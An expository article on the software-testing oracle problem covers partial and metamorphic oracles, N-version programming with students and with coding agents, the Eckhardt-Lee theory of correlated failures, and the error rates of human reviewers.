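# The oracle problem and testing with panels of fallible reviewers

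## What an oracle is and why one is often missing

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. It can be a table of expected values, a second program, a written requirement or a person looking at a screen. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable oracle. People who test compilers, simulations and search engines have faced it for decades. It has spread as companies use language models, because a model that answers in free text can give a good answer that nobody wrote down beforehand. Testers without a reliable oracle use several unreliable ones instead, including partial checks, competing programs, human reviewers and, increasingly, other language models. What testers can conclude from these depends on how often each one errs and whether they err on the same outputs.

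### The four parts of a test

Every test has an input, a system under test (the program, model or service whose outputs the tester wants to judge), an output and an oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates these parts with a function called isLeapYear. The tester enters 1900 and the function returns false. To judge that output, the tester needs the calendar rule that a leap year must be divisible by 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400. The year 1900 is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so the function is right. A tester who remembered only the first part of the rule would have wrongly reported a bug. The rule is the oracle here, and it has to come from outside the input, the function and the output.

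An oracle predicts the expected outcome and compares the actual output with it (Patel and Hierons, 2018, *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*). The comparison is trivial when a program identifies leap years, but it may be harder than the prediction when the output is a paragraph of prose, because a good paragraph can differ in every word from the one the tester expected.

Predicting a program's correct output is hard. *Nexus* (2025), a paper on generating oracles with language models, reports a preliminary experiment in which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote complete tests from plain-language descriptions of programming tasks. The researchers then traced each incorrect test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of such tasks, 89% of the errors were in the expected output and 11% were in the input. The model was weak even for its time. A stronger one would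 surely write fewer bad tests, but the experiment doesn't show whether its errors would split the same way.

### Howden's term and Weyuker's objection

The term "test oracle" first appeared in a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. In a 1981 text, which the testing consultant Michael Bolton reproduces on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the requirements. On this account, testing requires such a mechanism.

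Elaine Weyuker wrote in an earlier version of her paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that it is unusual for an oracle "to be pragmatically attainable or even to ...". Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, quotes the line in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Her clearest example is a program written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Engineers write a simulation of the stresses in a new bridge because they cannot work the figures out by hand, so they have no figures to check the simulation against.

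Weyuker's own argument shows that "non-testable" is too strong a word for these programs. A tester who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 can still reject an answer of 7,000,000. A check that can expose some faults without knowledge of the full correct answer is called a partial oracle, and testers mostly rely on them. According to Kaner, working testers did not appreciate the extent of the oracle problem until Doug Hoffman, another tester, explained it at a conference in 1998.

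### Where oracles come from

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), by Barr, Harman and colleagues, is the standard survey of the field. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (what the tester did to the system, and what the tester then observed) to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle returns no verdict for some sequences. The survey contrasts this with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that has a verdict for every sequence and is always right. Nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases, but it is useful as a point of comparison. It is the verdict that would be right by the standard the tester means to apply, whether or not anyone knows it.

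Barr and colleagues gathered 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by the source of the oracle.

Specified oracles, the subject of 317 publications, judge behaviour against a formal specification. Usually nobody has written such a specification. Where one exists, it simplifies the system, so it may permit behaviour that cannot occur or omit behaviour that matters. Someone must also work out whether the program's concrete output matches an abstract result written in logical notation.

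Derived oracles (245 publications) draw on documentation, records of past runs, a second implementation, or an earlier version of the same program. In regression testing, testers treat the previous version as the oracle for the next. This catches faults that the new version introduces but misses any that the old version already had. Tests written by language models have the same weakness. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), capturing intended rather than observed behaviour remains a fundamental challenge for such tests. A test that expects the faulty behaviour passes and still covers the code, so it scores well on both pass rate and coverage.

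An implicit oracle (76 publications) requires no knowledge of the particular program, because crashes, deadlocks and memory leaks are nearly always faults. Testers can therefore run a program on millions of random inputs and watch for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. This misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash. A crash is also not always a fault, since some systems are designed to find crashes.

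When all of these fail, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. The survey found only 56 publications on coping without an automated oracle, mostly about saving that person's time, for example with smaller test suites or inputs that are easier to understand. People also make mistakes when judging. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment with Daikon, a tool that infers rules a program appears to follow from its runs. People asked to separate the correct rules from the incorrect ones misclassified half of the incorrect ones.

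Nearly half of the research addressed the case where a specification exists, even though, according to the survey itself, most testers in industry have neither formal specifications nor automated partial oracles. The counts come from keyword searches and are rough.

Language models have since added a kind of oracle that fits none of the survey's classes. Mughal and Bilal keep those classes, renaming and splitting some, and add the "model-parametric" oracle, which relies only on what a model learned in training. They propose asking what one could point to in defence of a verdict. A tester who rejects a leap-year function can point to the calendar rule, but a model judging from its own knowledge leaves nothing comparable to inspect, even when it is right. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without any specification.

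### Three ways to lack an answer

To say that a system has no specification can mean three quite different things, and the remedy for one is useless for another.

Sometimes a correct answer exists but takes a lot of work to find. If a warehouse program reports 41,318 boxes in stock, the owner could check the figure by closing for a weekend and counting. A tester can check part of it by counting one aisle, and can look for easily spotted signs of trouble in the meantime. A reader of DevelopSense described looking for such signs in a tool for complex rule-based calculations. Only a subject expert could supply the expected results, and the expert was slow. While waiting, the tester found at least two places where the calculation was definitely wrong, without knowing the right figure for either. The programmers had fixed both by the time the expert's examples arrived.

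Other tasks are hard to check because many answers are acceptable. If ten people write a thank-you note for the same present, they will produce ten different notes, most of them fine, and a checker who compares each one with a single model note will reject good ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, as "distributional rather than point-valued". The same request can produce different and equally acceptable responses on different runs, and what is acceptable may depend on whether the person asking is a product manager or a technical lead. Ground truth still exists, but it is whether each individual output is acceptable.

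The third situation arises when people have not agreed on what counts as correct. Bolton gives the example of outdoor temperature. One neighbour reads a thermometer in the shade over grass, another reads one in the sun over pavement, and they get different numbers. Both thermometers work, and reading them more carefully would not remove the difference. Until somebody decides where the thermometer belongs, there is no ground truth, and two reviewers can disagree without either having made a mistake.

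One system can have all three problems at once. Suppose a language model answers messages for an online shop, and a customer writes that a parcel is late. The reply gives the parcel's location, which someone could check by phoning the carrier. It includes an apology, which could be worded well in many ways. It also offers a voucher, but the shop's managers have never decided who should get one.

### Fallible oracles, or witnesses

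Bolton and his collaborator James Bach conclude from such cases that every oracle is a heuristic, a method that is useful but sometimes wrong. They define an oracle as "a means by which we recognize a problem", which doesn't mention correctness. For several years the definition read "a principle or mechanism", but they widened it when they noticed that a person's opinion, or a feeling that something is off, can also reveal a problem. On this view, passing a test doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the checking program may have its own bugs, the reference document may be out of date, or the expert may have forgotten something.

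In DevelopSense's *Oracles and The Right Answer*, Bolton has a sceptical colleague raise mathematics as an apparent exception, and replies with 61 + 45. Arithmetic gives 106, but on many computer systems before 2000, which displayed years as two digits, adding 45 years to "61" gave "06", as the programmers wanted. The example shows that somebody has to choose a standard before an answer can be right, which is a weaker claim than Bolton's. Once the standard is fixed, as the calendar fixes it for leap years, an oracle for a narrow question can be as good as certain.

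Hoffman argues, as Kaner retells it, that no tester can list everything that should be true when a test ends. A program that adds 2 and 2 may correctly return 4 but also take ten hours, fill the memory, delete a file or send an unauthorised email. Even with a complete list, a tester could not check everything on it, because each diagnostic changes the state of the machine that the next one examines. An oracle can therefore be right about everything it checks and still pass a broken program.

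Bach and Bolton list eight kinds of consistency for testers to look for, including consistency with the product's history, comparable products, the maker's claims and the user's expectations. Kaner finds the list helpful for explaining a bug to someone else but nearly worthless for designing automated tests. On exam after exam, he asked students for a check specific enough for a machine to run, and they recited the list instead. He also knows of no research showing that testers think by making such comparisons. He admits that his evidence comes from his own classroom, but his complaint is a serious one for anyone who wants to automate a verdict, because a program cannot compute whether a product is "consistent with purpose".

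The word "oracle" overstates how reliable a verdict is. A protocol tester's blog post, *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* (2026), uses the term "fallible witnesses" instead, which fits better. A witness is any fallible source of a verdict on an output, whether a person, a program, a check or a model. The oracle is whatever settles the verdict, so a reviewer whose word settles every case is both witness and oracle. When three reviewers vote, each of them is a witness and the vote is the oracle.

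### Two ways to be wrong

A witness can make two kinds of error, which Kaner calls the miss and the false alarm. A miss is passing a faulty output, and a false alarm is flagging a good one. The detection rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of faulty outputs that the witness flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the witness flags, or one minus what the statisticians call specificity.

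Suppose the support assistant has produced 1,000 replies, 200 of them faulty, and a reviewer reads them all. The reviewer has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good replies | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The reviewer flags 240 replies, of which 160 (67%) are faulty. One flag in three is therefore wrong, even though the false alarm rate is only 10%, because that rate applies to the good replies, and there are four times as many good replies as faulty ones. Of the 760 replies that pass, 40 are faulty, or about one in nineteen.

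How far to trust a flag thus depends on how common faults are, as well as on the reviewer. If $p$ is the share of outputs that are faulty, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged outputs that really are faulty is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.2$ this gives $0.16 / 0.24$, the 67% above. If the shop improves the assistant until only 20 replies in 1,000 are faulty, the same, equally accurate reviewer flags 16 faulty replies and 98 good ones. A flag is then right only 14% of the time.

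The two rates correspond to terms that Barr and colleagues define. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, which means a detection rate of 100%, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which means a false-alarm rate of zero. In general, no oracle is both. If a reviewer flagged replies by tossing a coin, both rates would be about 50% and the flags would carry no information, because flags are informative only when the two rates differ.

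To calculate either rate, though, someone must already know which 200 replies are faulty. The shop sees only 240 flags and 760 passes, which is also what a flawless reviewer would produce from a batch with 240 faulty replies.

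## Partial checks and rival programs as witnesses

Without an answer key, a tester can still reject many outputs automatically. An output may break a rule that every correct output obeys, contradict another output of the same program, or differ from a rival program's output for the same input. A tester can often work out in advance which errors these checks will miss by asking which wrong programs would pass them.

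### Checks on a single output

A check for crashes doesn't examine the input. *TerzoN* (Davis, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a testing tool of that name, gives the example of a program that turns Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. Given "VLX", which isn't a valid numeral, the program returns 65. It doesn't crash and 65 is an ordinary number, so an implicit oracle passes the result.

A stated property is a rule that every correct output must satisfy. In property-based testing, the tester writes the rule as a short piece of code, and a tool checks it against the program's outputs for hundreds of random inputs. One of the programs that Davis and colleagues used splits a whole number into its prime factors, so that 12 becomes 2, 2 and 3. For that input, the rule "every number in the output is prime" rejects 4 and 3 but accepts 2 and 3, even though they multiply to 6. Adding a second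 rule, that the factors multiply to the input, excludes every wrong output because each whole number has only one prime factorization, but few programs have such a simple and complete set of rules.

For the Roman numerals, a natural property to test is the round trip, where converting a number to a numeral and back should return the original number. If both converters treat IIII as the numeral for 4, the test passes despite the mistake. The round trip also wouldn't find the fault with "VLX", because a working number-to-numeral converter never produces that string.

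Comparison with an earlier version misses old faults and flags every deliberate change, so someone has to separate the improvements from the new faults. It also can't check a new feature. With a language model, a plain text comparison would even flag harmless differences in wording between two runs of the same version.

### Metamorphic relations

Testers can also compare a program's outputs on different inputs. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed testing with such rules in 1998. The tester runs the program on a source input and on a follow-up input derived from it, then checks the two outputs against the rule.

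The sine function is the usual illustration. Few people know the sine of 1 by heart (the angle is in radians), but $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ for every $x$. Suppose a programmer computes the sine from only the first three terms of its infinite series:

$$x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120}$$

The program returns 0.8417 for $x = 1$ and 0.8800 for $\pi - 1$. The two results should be equal, so at least one is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the relation alone.

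Checking another true relation, $\sin(-x) = -\sin x$, would not have revealed this fault. Each term of the shortened series changes sign when $x$ does, so the faulty program satisfies the relation exactly. The table shows the results of checking three wrong programs against three relations.

| Relation | Shortened series | Returns $2\sin x$ | Returns $-\sin x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ | Caught | Missed | Missed |
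| $\sin(-x) = -\sin x$ | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| $\sin^2 x + \sin^2(\pi/2 - x) = 1$ | Caught | Caught | Missed |

The last program passes all three relations and is wrong almost everywhere. A single known value, $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$, would expose it.

Relations for a language-model product look much the same. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant whether boots bought 40 days ago can be returned for a refund. The tester changes "40" to "10" and asks again. If the assistant grants the refund at 40 days but refuses it at 10, at least one reply must be wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the shop's limit. But if the limit is 30 days and the assistant consistently applies 60, it grants both refunds, which fits the relation even though the 40-day refund is wrong.

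A second relation is that rewording the question should not change the answer. Checking this produces false alarms. If the tester's software rewords "40 days ago" as "last month", it has changed the facts slightly, and a different answer may be justified. A person or program also has to judge whether two free-text replies give the same answer, and will sometimes get that wrong.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports a large trial of the method. Terragni's group collected 191 relations from the research literature on language processing, programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. The average failure rate was 18%, and for some relations it reached 80%. About 62% of the 937 violations the group inspected by hand were real faults. The models are old, so the 18% is weak evidence about current ones, but the false alarms come mostly from language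 itself. A misspelling can turn one word into another, two different answers can both be acceptable, or a similarity score can misjudge whether two answers match.

The 62% is the share of flags that are right. If that share held throughout, a million tests with an 18% failure rate would produce 180,000 flags, about 68,000 of them false. Terragni is surely right that writing one relation takes less work than writing a million labels, but sorting that many flags is also a lot of work. To avoid the sorting, a team can follow one of his suggestions and run the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, watching for a jump in the failure rate. This works as long as the false alarms stay roughly constant from one version to the next. The detection rate is unknown because the group inspected only violations and so can't tell how many faulty answers passed.

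### Combining checks in one tool

When several checks apply to the same output, someone has to decide which one prevails. Davis and colleagues use a composite oracle, which ranks the oracles and gives one verdict for each run of the program. TerzoN, the tool they built around it, works inside a code editor. It generates random inputs for a function, runs the function, and lists the inputs, outputs and verdicts in a table. The engineer can click on any output to mark it right or wrong, and can also write properties as code.

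The engineer's marks and properties outrank the implicit oracle, because crashing or returning "not a number" may be correct on some inputs. Marks and properties rank equally, so if they contradict each other, TerzoN gives no verdict and lists the case under a "Disagree" tab. Where the engineer has supplied neither, the implicit oracle decides, so "VLX", with its output of 65, counts as a pass until somebody notices it.

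The tab helped engineers find mistakes in their tests. One engineer marked an output of "not a number" as wrong, then wrote a property requiring that the output not be less than zero. The code was in TypeScript, where "not a number" isn't less than zero, so the property accepted the output the engineer had just rejected. The contradiction exposed the badly written property, which would otherwise have kept accepting bad outputs.

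In the user study, fourteen professional engineers each tested three programs from a pool of four, some with TerzoN and some with fast-check, a popular property-based testing tool. Every program was at most 40 lines long and contained two bugs, and the engineers had 15 minutes per program. They triggered 31 of 42 possible bugs with TerzoN and 18 of 42 with fast-check. With TerzoN they also described the bugs more accurately, scoring 48 of 84 possible points compared with 20, and finished about 16% faster. On one of the four programs, TerzoN users triggered no more bugs than fast-check users did.

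It is hard to say how much of this came from combining oracles. TerzoN shows every result in a sortable table, whereas property-based tools typically stop at the first failure. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their study design can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the oracle. The time limit also cut short 11 of the 21 fast-check sessions but only 6 of the 21 with TerzoN. The Disagree tab appeared for seven of the 14 engineers, so contradictions between witnesses were common enough to matter.

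### A second program as the judge

In 1981 Elaine Weyuker and the logician Martin Davis proposed a way to test the programs that Weyuker called non-testable. A second team writes another program to the same specification, and its outputs take the place of the expected answers. Weyuker and Davis called the second program a pseudo-oracle. Differential testing applies the same idea to any programs that ought to agree, such as two compilers for one language. The tester gives them the same inputs and investigates each disagreement.

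If the specification allows only one answer, a disagreement between two programs proves that at least one is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because both programs could make the same mistake. In the early 1980s some engineers thought this unlikely enough to ignore. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) recounts their argument. Because working out correct answers for safety-critical software is slow and expensive, they proposed that developers write two versions, run both on a huge number of inputs and accept every output on which the versions agree. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in a million.

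N-version programming relied on the same assumption once the software was in service, running several versions side by side and taking the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if the outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs disagreed. Yet nobody had properly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Two earlier experiments treated agreed outputs as correct, so shared errors would have gone undetected.

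### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each write the same program. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system. It had to use simulated radar echoes to work out whether 15 conditions held, combine them according to a table of settings, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, ending with the launch decision.

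An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions only by email. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

The main run then tested the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version. The gold program had survived several million tests in the earlier experiment and a line-by-line review at Virginia. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's. A fault shared by the gold program and all 27 versions would have stayed hidden, but it would only have made the true dependence stronger than the measured one.

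The students' programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But they failed together far too often. Write $p_i$ for the share of inputs on which version $i$ fails. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is what remains after subtracting the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does:

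$$1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j)$$

At the failure rates Knight and Leveson measured, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. They observed 1,255, roughly ten times the expected number and about 100 standard deviations above it.

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

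Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 of those. By chance they would have shared about 0.3 failures. A tester who used version 20 as a pseudo-oracle for version 8 would have been comparing with a wrong answer every time version 8 was wrong. Other pairs shared far fewer failures. Version 9 failed on 53 inputs and shared only two of them with any program from Irvine. But a tester without a gold program can't tell which kind of pair they have.

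Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. One condition required the program to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers have limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

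Having many versions still helps. No input defeated more than eight of the 27 programs, so comparing all 27 would have flagged every failure that the gold program caught, and a majority vote would have been right every time. Few projects can pay for 27 programs. Using the same data, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a majority vote among three programs cut the average failure rate about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the reduction would have been roughly 600-fold. In another set of programs, from a NASA-led experiment, they found gains from twofold to 64-fold, depending on the operating conditions. To know its own gain, a project has to measure the dependence between its versions' failures, which takes a very long time because good software rarely fails.

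### The dispute over the result

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a casual process and that stricter development would have removed most of the faults before the main run. In the critics' own experiment, six programs had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

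Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is not enough, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They had been puzzled to see this in their own data, where the faults behind a joint failure were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published failure rates for its six programs or tested whether the failures were independent. The NASA experiment had tested for independence, using 20 programs developed by methods close to UCLA's, and there too the failures were not independent.

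They also pointed out that their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published figures. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so its programmers had less room for diversity than the students did.

One of the critics' objections has some force for testing. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted a majority of failed versions as a system failure even when the wrong outputs differed from one another. Knight and Leveson replied that a flight computer that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is true of an aircraft, but in testing, two different wrong answers are useful because the disagreement prompts someone to investigate. For testing, then, 1,255 is an upper limit on the number of inputs where versions shared a wrong answer. Disagreement can't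 expose shared failures in the launch decision itself, since two programs that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this one program, and that reliability estimates that assume it may be far too optimistic. They did not say that N-version programming never works. Their critics conjectured, without data, that a better process would restore independence.

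### Why separate authors fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that even programs written by people who never spoke to each other tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might have been hired to write the program. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of them whose program would fail on it. Now choose two programmers at random. On a given input the first one's program fails with probability $\theta(x)$ and so does the second one's, and since the choices are independent, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. To get the overall rate of joint failure, average this over all the inputs that occur in use:

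$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The average failure rate of one version is $E[\theta]$, so if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on an input with probability $(E[\theta])^2$. The true probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally hard. A low failure rate therefore doesn't make failures independent, and Eckhardt and Lee think a constant $\theta$ is unlikely in most applications.

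Take a million inputs of which 1% are hard:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that one version fails | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% |
| Expected failures of one version | 990 | 2,000 | 2,990 |
| Expected joint failures of two versions | 1 | 400 | 401 |

The expected number of joint failures is 401, about 45 times the nine or so predicted by squaring the overall failure rate of 0.299%. Among the hard inputs alone, the two versions fail independently. Each fails on 20% of them, and both fail on 4%, or 400 in 10,000. The failures are dependent overall because hard inputs are mixed with easier ones. If the first version has failed, the input was probably hard, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.3% to 13%.

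The effect can be slight. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate it with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the condition chosen at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of throws instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The theorem describes an average over all the pairs of programs that might have been drawn. A particular pair can fail on entirely different inputs, which is why version 9 could be a good check on programs from Irvine even though the students' failures were dependent overall. The theorem also does not specify what makes an input hard, which could be tricky geometry, a vague sentence in the specification or a gap in what everyone learned at school. Knight and Leveson asked their students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly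 similar.

Difficulty also limits how much extra versions help. Adding versions to a majority vote reduces failures on inputs that fewer than half of the programmers would get wrong, but increases them on harder inputs. If 60% would get an input wrong, one version fails with probability 60%, a majority of three with 65% and a majority of five with 68%. Even without such inputs, extra versions help less than they would if versions failed independently. For one invented but plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that reaching a failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five under independence.

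A manager can try to do better by making the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case, which they call forced diversity. If teams using method A find input $x$ hard to the degree $\theta_A(x)$, and teams using method B to the degree $\theta_B(x)$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose that each method has its own 10,000 hard inputs, with no overlap, and that the failure rates are as in the table. Two versions then fail together on about five inputs in a million, fewer than the nine expected under independence. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that diverse versions can therefore, in theory, do better than independent ones. To achieve this, a manager would need to know which methods tend to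 fail on different inputs, which can't be learned from the methods' names.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Hiring 27 programmers used to be the expensive part of such an experiment. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software, have made that part cheap. They come from several companies and can write in any language, so they look like a ready source of pseudo-oracles, if they don't all make the same mistakes.

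Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification, word for word, to five agent systems running 23 models between them. Each combination of system and model wrote one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust, making 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave wrong answers on the 200 admission tests. The remaining 48 were run on a million random inputs and checked against a new Python reference program.

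Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicted 115. That ratio of 3.7 looks mild next to the students' ten, but it understates the dependence. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, and chance overlaps with that program account for roughly three-quarters of the expected 115. The separate figures for each language are more telling:

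| Language | Programs | Expected joint failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 |
| Python | 18 | 24.0 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 |
| All | 48 | 115.4 | 429 |

The three sets of 419 must be nearly identical, because the whole pool had only 429 inputs with joint failures. Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to two of the 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program has to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty program reports that they don't.

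Changing the language or the supplier didn't reliably help. Ron and colleagues compared failures between programs from different agent systems. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so comparing one of them with a program that had the circle error would have exposed the error. But a tester choosing a supplier beforehand couldn't have known to pick Codex.

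Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say which of two angles to compare and the choice matters in borderline cases. It fits the circle error less well, because the requirement there is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post on the new experiment, notes that people often blame the shared specification for mistakes that programs share, but that its author knows of no published study of the question. Settling it would take several independently written specifications of the same task. The agents' errors could also come from the overlapping training data their models learned from.

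Ron and colleagues also had all 17,296 possible groups of three among the 48 programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they regard as strong evidence that the technique is worth using. But much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting corrected errors that only one member of a group made, but not the circle error when two members shared it, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

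## How reliable human reviewers are

When no program can settle whether an output is correct, testers ask a person. People often give two different verdicts on the same item, and by any fixed standard at least one is wrong. Barr and colleagues mention another view, that a human oracle could count as correct by definition, which would make correctness subjective. How much reviewers' errors matter depends on how their verdicts are used. Reviewers who often disagree can still rank search engines reliably. But in one medical exam, examiners who agreed closely with each other failed a student who would have passed if the examiners had got the facts right.

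### Where errors enter a verdict

Someone tells the reviewer what to judge and by what standard. The reviewer then looks at the output, compares it with the standard and records a label. Mistakes can happen at every step, including in the instructions.

For *CrowdOracles* (2013), Pastore, Mariani and Fraser hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge test assertions. An assertion is a line of test code that states an expected result, such as that a new list is empty. A tool had generated the assertions by running faulty Java programs and recording what they returned, so some of the "expected" results were wrong. The workers compared each assertion with the program's documentation and could accept it, correct it, remove it, or reply that the documentation didn't settle the matter. The researchers knew the right answers because they had also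 run the tests on fault-free versions of the programs.

At first anyone could take part. Fifty workers judged each of four easy tests, which contained nine assertions between them, and chose the right option 38% of the time. They recognized only 20% of the faulty assertions as faulty. The researchers then admitted only workers who had passed a short quiz on similar code, and 20 of these judged each test in a larger set. The published counts give the following rates:

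| | Simple cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 50 | 7 |
| Verdicts | 1,000 | 140 |
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 69% |
| Detection rate | 87% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 8% | 38% |

The simple cases all came from one well-documented piece of Java, and the hard ones from real bugs in two open-source libraries. Seven assertions are too few for a precise estimate, but the false alarms had an identifiable cause. In one hard case, the code created a table with an "initial capacity" of 174, and workers expected the table to report a capacity of 174. It correctly reported 3, because this library uses the number only to estimate a suitable size. The documentation didn't make this clear, so many workers who had looked carefully enough made the same mistake.

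Screening also took time. The open crowd returned 20 sets of answers in a median of four hours, while 15 sets from qualified workers took 26 days.

Every worker in this experiment saw the program's answer before judging it. A person who reads that 5 plus 3 is 0 will object, but with less familiar code, people can easily accept a value they would never have worked out themselves. This could be why the unqualified workers accepted most of the faulty assertions, but it could also be because they didn't know Java. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a second group who wrote down the expected value before seeing the program's.

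### Details that reviewers miss or invent

Even experts with a clear standard misremember what they have watched. In *Quality Action Assurance*, Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026) studied four clinical examiners who each graded the same 30 final-year medical students on treating a sick child in a 12-minute virtual-reality emergency. The examiners described aloud what they saw each student do, then filled in a grading form and explained their grades. The researchers checked each claim about a student's actions against a record built from the video and the simulator's log.

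Of the 120 transcripts, 73 (61%) contained at least one false claim, and there were 104 errors in total. In half of the errors, the examiner reported something the student had not done. One examiner, for instance, wrongly said that a student had requested a lumbar puncture and later marked the student down for it. In the other half, the action was real but the examiner attached it to the wrong person, such as the child instead of the carer. That can matter a great deal, because only the carer in this scenario could report the child's penicillin allergy.

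The examiners erred in different ways. One made 21 errors of invention and 8 of attribution, while another made 4 errors of invention and 19 of attribution. These numbers come from a single scenario, and one researcher identified all the errors, though checking whether a log contains an action requires little judgment. Talking while watching may also have made the examiners less accurate than usual.

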